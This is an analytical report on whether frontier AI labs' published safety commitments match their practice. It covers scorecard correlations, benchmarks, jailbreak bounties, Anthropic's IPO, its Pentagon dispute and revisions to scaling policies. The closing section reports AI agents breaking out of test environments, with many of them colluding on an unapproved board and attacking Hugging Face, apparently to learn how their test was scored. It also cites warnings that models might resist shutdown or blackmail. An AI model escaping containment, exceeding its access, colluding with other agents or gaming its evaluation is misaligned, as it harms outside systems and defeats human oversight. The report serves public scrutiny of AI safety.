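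Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, since their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. It has a point, because companies lose marks on one indicator if users can strip out a model's safeguards. But openness doesn't explain why Mistral had no published framework.

Some of the scorecards share evidence or researchers, so agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it looks. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, along with much of the evidence. Two of the researchers who scored the White House commitments, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, also worked on the transparency index.

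### Do labs that share more do less harm?

The institute's grades allow a rough test of the link between display and outcomes. The Information Sharing domain mostly covers display, including published specifications, signed codes and public statements, while Current Harms mostly covers outcomes, including test results and serious incidents. On the institute's scale, a B is worth 3 points, a C 2, a D 1 and an F 0, and a plus or minus adds or subtracts 0.3.

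| Company | Information Sharing | Current Harms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ (3.3) | B− (2.7) |
| OpenAI | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) |
| Google DeepMind | B− (2.7) | C (2.0) |
| Meta | D+ (1.3) | D− (0.7) |
| Z.ai | D (1.0) | C− (1.7) |
| Alibaba Cloud | D (1.0) | C− (1.7) |
| xAI | D (1.0) | F (0) |
| DeepSeek | D− (0.7) | D− (0.7) |
| Mistral | D− (0.7) | F (0) |

The averages are 1.6 for Information Sharing and 1.28 for Current Harms. Multiplying together each company's differences from the two averages and adding up the results gives 6.11. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences (8.10 and 7.36) gives a correlation of 0.79. On these figures, companies that share more also tend to have better records on harm.

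Without Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the correlation drops to 0.28. Z.ai and Alibaba share as little as xAI does but have much better grades for harm. Meta shares slightly more than all three but has a worse harm grade than Z.ai and Alibaba.

Neither figure can be compared with the one-third threshold in the earlier example of selection on two traits, because that threshold depended on made-up rewards and penalties, and Current Harms doesn't measure practice.

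The samples of nine and six companies are too small to establish how closely display and outcomes are linked. By the usual formula, a correlation of 0.28 among six companies is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.7 and 0.9. Removing the leaders also leaves only companies with Information Sharing grades between D− and D+, and a correlation tends to shrink when one of the measures hardly varies. The drop to 0.28 therefore doesn't show that the link exists only at the top.

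The higher figure has problems too. The same panel graded both domains, and a reviewer who admires a company's openness may judge its accidents more leniently. The three leading companies are also rich, and money can pay for both good documentation and well-behaved models.

The domains also combine different kinds of items. A company gets credit under Information Sharing for answering the institute's own survey. Current Harms includes military work, which some reviewers counted against Anthropic, and watermarking, which is a safeguard rather than a harm. If the reviewers had weighted these items differently, the correlation would have changed even if the companies had not.

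Another pair of domains looks like a better match for pledges and practice. Safety Frameworks covers written policies, while Risk Assessment is supposed to cover tests that companies have carried out. The correlation between these grades is 0.95, and still 0.87 without the top three companies. But reviewers learn about most of the tests from the companies' own reports. A lab that writes a detailed framework probably also writes a detailed system card, so the correlation may largely be between two displays of safety.

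### Safety tests as an outside measure

Outsiders can test a released model without relying on the lab's account of its own safety practice. The results are a more independent measure of safety than anything based on documents, but only if the tests measure safety. Ren, Basart and colleagues cast doubt on that in 2024, when they found that scores on many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability.

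The Center for AI Safety, where Dan Hendrycks works, has since put together a dashboard of six tests that are supposed to avoid this problem. They measure, for example, whether a model lies under pressure, whether it refuses dangerous virology questions, and whether attackers can hijack it when it acts as an agent. The Future of Life Institute included the dashboard in its index because these traits don't automatically improve as models get larger. The institute doesn't claim this about HELM Safety and AIR-Bench, two sets of tests from Stanford University that mostly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. Meta's latest model had no results on any of these tests.

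| Company | Information Sharing | HELM Safety (higher is better) | AIR-Bench (higher is better) | Dashboard (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | 0.96 | 0.86 | 34.8 |
| OpenAI | B− | 0.97 | 0.93 | 42.3 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | 0.87 | 0.77 | 57.7 |
| Z.ai | D | 0.81 | 0.94 | 54.5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D | 0.98 | 0.86 | 56.3 |
| xAI | D | 0.87 | 0.77 | 47.1 |
| DeepSeek | D− | 0.80 | 0.78 | 60.2 |
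| Mistral | D− | 0.67 | 0.40 | 69.3 |

Labs with better grades for Information Sharing tended to score better on HELM Safety (correlation 0.60), AIR-Bench (0.38) and the dashboard (0.71, counting lower scores as better). The strongest correlation is with the dashboard, whose tests are the least likely to be measuring capability, which is mildly encouraging. Reviewers' opinions did not affect the test scores, so a reviewer's fondness for a company could have biased only the grades.

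These correlations are fragile, though. The dashboard correlation falls from 0.71 to about 0.15 without Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's HELM average leaves out one of the five tests, a social bias test on which its model scored zero. That test is scored by exact matching, so the model may have scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format. Counting the zero would lower Google's average to 0.70 and the correlation from 0.60 to 0.32. Google's AIR-Bench average also needs checking, because it is lower than all four category scores it should be based on.

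In the table, some companies' safety disclosures are a poor match for their models' behaviour. Alibaba has a D for Information Sharing but the best HELM score. The reviewers rated xAI's disclosures far below Google DeepMind's, but xAI equals Google DeepMind on both Stanford tests and beats it on the dashboard. A customer who chose between these two companies by how much they publish about safety would have picked Google DeepMind, whose model did no better.

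The dashboard's average also hides large differences. Its virology figures are apparently the percentage of dangerous questions that a model failed to refuse. If so, xAI's model failed on 44%, close to Anthropic's 42%, while OpenAI's failed on 84% and Google's on nearly all of them. But on the test of attacks on agents, where lower is better, xAI scored 90 and Anthropic scored 45. A lab could truthfully advertise only the results that favor it.

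A good score can itself become a display of safety. Once investors or officials pay attention to a benchmark, a lab can train its model to refuse the kind of question it contains without making the model much safer elsewhere. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests, so outsiders would struggle to notice. Test makers can keep some questions secret, so that a lab has to improve the behaviour itself to do well on them.

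Even a perfect test of a released model would not cover the lab's security and release decisions, and Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models did not cover them. A careful lab may also release a model with weak refusals because it has checked that the model can't do much damage. The Future of Life Institute treats benchmark scores as a minimum standard, and its reviewers noted that companies with strong scores had still released products linked to serious harm.

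People who try hard to break a model's safeguards should learn more about them than a fixed set of questions can reveal. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a method that gets past its safeguards across a wide range of harmful biological questions. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find one that worked on all five of its test questions for GPT-5.5. But both companies require participants to sign confidentiality agreements, and OpenAI's agreement covers their prompts and findings. The programmes may well improve safety practice, but outsiders can't use them to compare the labs' safeguards unless the companies publish how many people tried, for how long, and how often they succeeded. xAI's programme excludes the behaviour of its models. Google lets researchers decide when to publish their findings, although they may lose the reward if they publish in a way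 that endangers users.

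## Where money, staff, customers and official favour have gone

Anthropic received the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's latest index, and in November 2026 it completed the largest initial public offering (IPO, a company's first sale of shares to the public) on record. The IPO doesn't show whether investors were rewarding Anthropic's safety, because the company also had popular models and fast-growing sales, which investors reward in any company. The evidence on staff and customers doesn't separate the effect of safety from that of the product either. Separating them would require cases where a lab's safety, or its reputation for safety, changed while its product stayed the same.

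### What investors paid for

Anthropic sold about 980 million shares at $83 each, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed eight days earlier, and raised $81.3 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The previous record was the $75 billion that SpaceX raised in June. SpaceX's AI business, xAI, failed the institute's index. At the offer prices, SpaceX was worth about $1.77 trillion and Anthropic about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that employees and others have rights to. A poor safety reputation evidently didn't keep investors away, but SpaceX also launches rockets and sells satellite internet, so the two prices don't show what investors would pay for a safer lab.

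Anthropic's valuation has mostly followed its sales. The 2025 figures come from Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and the 2026 revenue figure is third-quarter revenue multiplied by four.

| | July 2025 | November 2026, at the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| Valuation | $61 billion | $1.1 trillion (existing shares) to $1.5 trillion (all rights to shares) |
| Annualized revenue | $4.5 billion | $68 billion |
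| Valuation divided by revenue | 14 | 16 to 22 |

Revenue grew about fifteenfold, while the valuation grew eighteen- to twenty-fivefold. Investors therefore paid more per dollar of revenue, which may reflect a premium for safety or just an expectation of faster growth.

Some of the largest investors also stood to gain as Anthropic's suppliers. Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and three other chip companies bought $26 billion of shares in a private placement alongside the IPO. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, so its suppliers gain from its growth regardless of how carefully it works.

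Sales can't explain Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion valuation, but the fame of its founder, Ilya Sutskever, could. To find out whether his promise of safety raised the valuation, we would have to compare his company with a start-up whose founder was equally famous but made no such promise.

Anthropic's legal structure gives investors less control than usual. The company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors could discount the stock because of this. The seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from the shareholders, elects four of the seven directors. Before the company published these details, the financial research firm PitchBook (2026) scored its governance at 8.0 and expected the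 final score to fall between 5.5 and 8.5, depending on who would control the company and whether the trust would keep its status. Buyers still paid more than the proposed price range, so the arrangement can't have put off many of them. However, investors also accept founder control at technology companies with no safety mission.

### What the prospectus tells investors about safety

Anthropic published its S-1 prospectus on 26 October. According to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, 93 of its 335 pages describe risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing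 lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said the company was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

The length of the risk warnings in Anthropic's S-1 is weak evidence of how careful the company is, because US law requires companies to disclose risks to prospective shareholders, and a careless lab would have at least as many to disclose. Its commercial warnings are more informative. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic warned that failing to manage safety risks could harm its brand and its business, and that the rest of the industry might not adopt similar measures. The "race to the top" depends on such failures hurting a lab's business and on other labs adopting similar measures.

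The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought that Anthropic had played down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in its prospectus. By this account, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business. It described its core plan as having AI build better AI, and said it would lose to rivals if it failed at this. It would admit outside evaluators even if other labs didn't, but would slow down only if the whole industry did.

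On the day of the listing, Amodei sounded less conditional. He promised to pace training and release for "as long as is necessary" to be confident that the systems were safe, and not to bend to business or political pressure, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The founders' votes would protect him from shareholders who objected, but the company could still lose customers to a faster rival, the danger it described in the prospectus.

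### Whether warnings of danger help to sell shares

Critics have accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of using safety warnings to prepare for their stock market listings. In June 2026, after both companies had filed preliminary documents, the AI critic Gary Marcus told journalists that their talk of a possible slowdown came across as "pre-IPO marketing", according to Daily Sabah. In September, PitchBook analyst Harrison Rolfes made a similar charge in an Associated Press report, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety*. He thought the calls for caution seemed meant to win over investors, and that the companies were presenting themselves as the safest bet to shut out smaller competitors.

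An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to OpenAI's recent pause in training its most advanced models and said that people want to know companies are developing AI safely.

Anthropic's reply is accurate. It published *Core views* and Amodei testified to the Senate in 2023, so the IPO can't be the original reason for the warnings. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was already accusing Jack Clark of "fear-mongering" to get regulation that would favour Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their concern, but sincere warnings can still attract money. OpenAI's reply is stronger in one respect, because a pause in training costs a company more than a statement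 does.

Rolfes interpreted the companies' motives but gave no evidence about what investors did. If thezvi read the prospectus correctly, it also fits Rolfes's account poorly, because a company that expected danger to help sell its shares would have had little reason to play it down in a document written for buyers.

A lab that displays safety may be rewarded for capability. A warning, for example, may attract investors because it advertises how powerful a model is. *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment* (Hashim, 2026) reproduces a remark by the economist Robert Shiller, who suggested that attention to a "dangerously powerful" model may help a company sell more. In the same newsletter, Celia Ford describes a similar suspicion about AI companies that hire philosophers and economists. The public might take those experts' interest as a sign that the models must be extremely powerful.

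Researchers could separate the two rewards by comparing how investors react to a warning about a powerful new model and to a better safeguard on an old one. OpenAI's listing may offer a cruder comparison. Anthropic used risk-related language eight times as much as OpenAI in 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Hashim reported. If such language attracts investors, they should pay more for Anthropic than for OpenAI after allowing for sales and growth.

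Warnings can also win favour from officials. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns, told the Associated Press that the companies' talk was a way to "dissipate and redirect" political will for stronger action. Conrad Stosz, a former head of the US government's AI testing centre, noted that the companies weren't asking the centre for more oversight and were instead offering to choose their own evaluators. If officials accept that offer in place of inspection, they will have rewarded the companies for displaying safety.

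### Why researchers change employers

The most quoted evidence that safety attracts staff comes from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025). It found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic. Anthropic kept 80% of its hires through their second year, while DeepMind kept 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%.

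SignalFire took the retention figures from public LinkedIn profiles, which people may not keep up to date. Anthropic had only about 50 employees in 2022, so few people could have completed two years there. Chance alone could easily shift its figure by five points, so the two-point lead over DeepMind is meaningless, but the 13-point lead over OpenAI is harder to dismiss.

The ratios are also hard to interpret. SignalFire doesn't explain in its methods note whether they are adjusted for company size. If they aren't, and OpenAI had three times as many engineers as Anthropic, three engineers would move to Anthropic for every one who went the other way, even if engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. A fast-growing company also has more jobs to fill. SignalFire said some of the movement was to be expected because Anthropic was "the hot new startup".

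SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success in attracting engineers to researchers' autonomy, flexible work, clear career paths and Claude's popularity among developers, and did not mention safety. *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic* (Nolan, 2025) gave safety as a reason, citing Jan Leike, who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and criticised OpenAI for putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. Leike's stated reason is good evidence of his own motives, but he led safety research, so it is weaker evidence about most engineers.

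Other moves in Nolan's article fit a different explanation. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 OpenAI staff for her start-up, Thinking Machines Lab, before she announced it, so people were leaving OpenAI for more than one new company. OpenAI also reportedly offered bonuses of over $2 million, and at least $20 million in extra equity, to keep staff from joining Safe Superintelligence. If staff needed that much persuading to stay, the promise of safety or Sutskever's name must have attracted them, but we can't tell which from the offers. DeepMind's retention may partly reflect contracts that reportedly barred some researchers from joining rivals for six to twelve months.

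Researchers' moves between labs in 2026 don't consistently favour labs founded on safety. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* reported that the Nobel laureate John Jumper had left Google for Anthropic and Noam Shazeer had left for OpenAI. Lilian Weng, a co-founder of Thinking Machines, was reportedly returning to OpenAI to work on AI that improves AI. Safe Superintelligence lost its chief executive to Meta in 2025. Researchers told Axios that they cared about computing power, influence and the freedom to choose their technical approach, and some wanted equity before an IPO. According to one unnamed source, Amodei worried that new recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

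Departures may be more informative than hires, because people who leave a lab have seen its practice. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, quit in September 2026 and called for a pause in AI development. His departure counts against the idea that a safety mission always keeps safety-minded staff. Anthropic employees will have less financial reason to stay from the spring of 2027, when most restrictions on selling their shares expire. Their moves after that should be better evidence of their motives than the 2025 figures were.

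When several motives favour the same lab, records of job moves can't show how much each one mattered. Researchers could instead ask AI engineers to choose between hypothetical jobs in which pay, equity, computing power and safety record vary independently, as experiments on job seekers have done in other industries.

### Customers respond to the models

Anthropic attributes its success with business customers mostly to Claude's usefulness. In its prospectus, the company described people who "experience Claude's value firsthand" and then press their employers to adopt it, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Two large customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so their purchasing decisions can outweigh the preferences of many ordinary users.

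Anthropic's sales growth in 2026 suggests that model quality matters a great deal to customers. The Tech Portal's figures imply revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter, $11.5 billion in the second and $17 billion in the third, so quarterly growth slowed from about 143% to 47%. Thezvi attributed the slowdown mainly to Anthropic's models falling behind in practical quality, and expected a newer model, Opus 5.5, to reverse it. If that explanation is right, customers were responding to capability, while the company's mission stayed the same. But its safety reputation may have changed, since agents from leading labs hacked into outside websites around this time. Thezvi also mentioned customers' concerns about data retention and claims that sales are seasonally weak in the third quarter.

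### Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the closest thing to a natural experiment on how safety is rewarded, because it drew attention to Anthropic's limits on Claude although the model itself did not change. The company had a contract worth up to $200 million to supply AI for classified systems. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon replied that private suppliers could not dictate how it used technology it had bought.

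On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk. The government had historically reserved that label for foreign adversaries (Mondaq, *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, 2026). Hegseth also ordered military contractors to cut commercial ties with Anthropic. He made formal determinations under two laws on 3 March, and Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March.

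The courts disagreed about what the government had punished. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that officials had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising them in public. The National Law Review's *National Security Is “Not a Blank Check”* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo, which its research chief, Emil Michael, wrote after two of the three actions Anthropic challenged. In it, the Pentagon raised its estimate of the risk because of Anthropic's dealings with the press. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic kept secret access to its models after delivery, and conceded that the models were no riskier than other companies'.

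The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that it resulted from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and had nothing to do with the company's advocacy of AI safety, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The judges relied on a broader law, under which a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, describes two pieces of evidence that persuaded them: Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The dissenting judge thought that this law, too, required malicious intent.

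The government punished Anthropic either for its public statements (displayed safety), according to Lin, or for the limits it enforced (safety practice), according to the D.C. Circuit. In both accounts, Anthropic was penalized for being more restrictive than its customer wanted.

The Pentagon still wanted Anthropic's technology. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that, days before the designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply it. Officials later discussed using Anthropic's Mythos model for sensitive work. The military also used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed by the partisan site Freedom Bunker in *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This is an unusually clear case of a customer valuing a model's capability while penalising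 the limits on its use.

Some of the restrictions on Anthropic in 2026 were a response to its powerful models rather than its attitude, and officials treated OpenAI similarly for the same reason. In June the Commerce Department imposed export restrictions on two Anthropic models over cyber risk, and the company disabled them for all customers until the government lifted the restrictions. That month the White House also told OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 over the same kind of risk.

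Anthropic's opponents have since used its warnings against it. A think tank aligned with Trump cited the company's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI when it urged the full D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November.

### What the refusal cost, and who responded

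The $200 million contract was worth less than 2% of Anthropic's sales in the second quarter alone. Anthropic could lose more from contractors that drop Claude to protect their own Pentagon work. It claims to have lost billions of dollars in business, but no court has confirmed its estimate, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. The D.C. Circuit's ruling exposes contractors that rely on Claude to legal risk and disruption, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). But they must remove it only if a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing.

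Revenue more than doubled in the first full quarter after the designation, so most customers clearly didn't leave. New models and growing demand for AI could account for all of that growth, so it doesn't show that customers approved of the refusal. Sales might have grown even faster without the dispute.

More detailed records could isolate the effect. Daily app downloads and cancellations for Claude and its rivals between 27 February and the next major model release would show how consumers reacted while the products stayed much the same. Publicity might still account for part of any rise, so it would matter whether the new users stayed. Businesses with no military work would be the most informative, because contractors had a legal reason to leave whatever they thought of Anthropic. The company could also compare how many candidates accepted its job offers just before and just after the refusal,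 when its pay and prospects had hardly changed.

The refusal was also an unusually believable signal because the Pentagon confirmed it and had no wish to make Anthropic look good. A lab without firm limits would have had little reason to risk the contract and its business with military suppliers. But the refusal concerned how customers use Claude, so it is little evidence of how thoroughly Anthropic tests its models or protects them from theft.

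Investors paid more than the proposed price for the shares less than two months after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, so the exclusion didn't prevent a record sale. On 20 November, the day after trading began, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. The shares had closed at $97.17 the day before and were trading at around $87.63 before the market opened that morning. The former Trump adviser Steve Bannon complained about the timing. But *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported that the shares had already fallen from $111.50 during their first day, when US stock indexes were at seven-month lows. Michael was also repeating a position he had held since March, so his remarks gave investors little new information.

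## What labs did when safety commitments became costly

A lab's actions when a safety promise conflicts with its other goals are better evidence of its practice than the promise itself. In February 2026, Anthropic gave up its best-known safety promise. In the same week, it held to its limits on military use and lost its Pentagon work.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled loosely on the US government's rules for handling dangerous germs. Each level had its own security and release requirements. Models of the time, such as Claude 2, were at ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of being able to replicate on their own. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to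 comply with the safety procedures", and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement responding to the British government, the company said it was adopting the policy unilaterally and called the pause perhaps its most notable aspect.

Anthropic designed its testing schedule so that any pause would come before a model reached the dangerous level. It would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training that also counts improvements in method. The tests were supposed to trigger a warning while the model was still a sixfold increase short of the dangerous level. A model that passed the warning point just after one test would therefore still be short of the dangerous level at the next test.

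The policy gave Anthropic two ways to change its commitments. The board could amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic could also loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards imminent catastrophe, but only in consultation with governments and with as public an explanation as possible. Ordinary competition did not justify loosening the rules. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that other companies' dangerous models would not make it acceptable for its own to be dangerous, because that reasoning would lead to a "race to the bottom".

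At first, the policy placed only a small burden on Anthropic. The company's policy updates page (Anthropic, 2026) lists shortfalls it found in October 2024, when it reviewed the policy's first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and in one area the company had not designed them to establish the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk. It then lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, to avoid rushed work, and replaced the sixfold margin with a more general requirement. Both changes may have been sensible, but they also lowered the commitment to what the company had managed to do.

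### The missing tests for the next level

When Anthropic announced the policy in 2023, it also promised to write its ASL-4 tests and measures before it first trained an ASL-3 model, so that it would always know which danger to look for next. It dropped this promise in March 2025, saying that dangerous capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels and that keeping the promise would add unnecessary complexity.

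Two months later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. It applied ASL-3 protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make biological weapons. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out that the promised ASL-4 tests were missing. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that an October 2024 revision had changed what the levels meant. Anthropic later added, correctly, that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4, but the original promise had also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

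Anthropic had disclosed the change without drawing attention to it. Its updates page says that version 2.1 of the policy added a commitment to reconsider all the thresholds whenever the company upgraded its safeguards, but does not mention the promise this replaced. Readers had to open a marked-up copy of the policy to find it. The spokesperson stressed that changes needed the board's approval and consultation with the trust. However, the company's website listed only four directors at the time, although the trust was supposed to have appointed three of five by November 2024.

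Anthropic narrowed another requirement on 14 May 2025, shortly before the release. ASL-3 security no longer had to prevent model theft by sophisticated insiders or by insiders working for a foreign state. Previously, the policy had excluded only the most sophisticated state-backed insiders. Anthropic argued that few employees could carry out such a theft and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger. The argument may be right, but outsiders can't tell whether the company could have met the older standard.

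Anthropic also did some real safety work in this episode. It built classifiers, AI systems that screen requests and answers for dangerous material, to meet the ASL-3 requirements, and switched them on as a precaution before it was sure the model needed them. Obsolete wrote that the company appeared to be keeping most of its commitments. Anthropic did the work for the model it was about to sell but skipped the preparation for a later one, where customers or journalists would have been less likely to notice a delay.

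### Version 3.0 drops the unilateral pause

In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced it on 24 February.

| | Version 1.0, September 2023 | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic must stop | Whenever its safeguards lag behind its models | In two situations that depend on its rivals |
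| If rivals are careless | Their risks don't excuse Anthropic's | Anthropic must delay only if it has a significant lead |
| Future safeguards | Requirements for each level, written in advance | Public goals that are "not hard commitments" |
| Published evidence | Test results after release, where possible | Risk reports every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

Anthropic promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and no competitor is close, it must delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make that case, Anthropic must delay until its own precautions match theirs. Neither promise applies when a careless rival is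 close behind, which is when stopping would hurt Anthropic most. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it may still choose to stop in that situation, but it no longer promises to.

Anthropic mainly argued that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

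Anthropic (2026) gave three more practical reasons. First, its tests often had ambiguous results. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter either. Second, the US government had become less interested in regulation. Third, Anthropic could not meet the highest security requirements alone, since nobody could yet stop the most capable state hackers, according to a RAND report.

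The argument about rivals has some force. In Han and colleagues' model, too, developers that keep their pledges are careful only towards rivals that have also pledged. But Anthropic had considered careless rivals in 2023 and ruled them out as an excuse. It also conceded in version 3.0 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", which means it withdrew the promise before the promise had been tested.

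Anthropic's commitments may have been close to a real test. Two weeks before the change, the company had concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Anthropic said it could have defined the higher safety levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but rejected this because it went against the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would have been worse for outsiders, who would have kept trusting a promise that required almost nothing of the company.

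Futurism called the argument about rivals a "spurious justification" and noted that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had given Anthropic an ultimatum on the day the new policy came out. Despite the timing, the policy is unlikely to have been a concession to the Pentagon, because Anthropic then refused the ultimatum. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

Version 3.0 promises outsiders more information than earlier versions did. Anthropic must report on its progress towards its safety goals, and since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of any risk report. Even so, outsiders may have less assurance about what the company will do.

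The safety frameworks of Anthropic's rivals already allowed similar flexibility. OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it disclosed the change publicly. Under Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework, the company's adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too. Meta's framework, published the same month, reserved its strictest response for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so Meta could judge a dangerous model acceptable if an equally dangerous one existed elsewhere. Anthropic had rejected that reasoning in its 2023 footnote.

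According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's since 2023. But Anthropic revised its own framework to be closer to its competitors' on whether a company should stop unilaterally.

### OpenAI's 20% for alignment

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a new "Superalignment" team over four years. The specific figure should have made the promise easier to check. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike were to lead the team in finding ways to control AI far more capable than people.

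OpenAI's 20% promise applied only to the computing power it had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, it owed the team 20, or five a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If the company later secured 1,000 units, those 20 would be only 2% of the total. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while giving the team a much smaller share of its computing power than most readers would have expected.

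The promise became harder to keep once product teams needed the same chips. Fortune later reported that the Superalignment team never received its promised share. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported that Leike resigned in May 2024. Sutskever left the same week. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who left after them, including co-founder John Schulman. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would integrate the work into its other research.

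Outsiders learned of the shortfall from former OpenAI employees. If OpenAI had published how much computing power each team used every quarter, outsiders would have known sooner, and the company would have had to say what total the 20% was a share of.

### When agents escaped their tests

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of their test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The incidents gave outsiders an unplanned check on containment, the measures meant to prevent such escapes.

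OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI worked out only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked.

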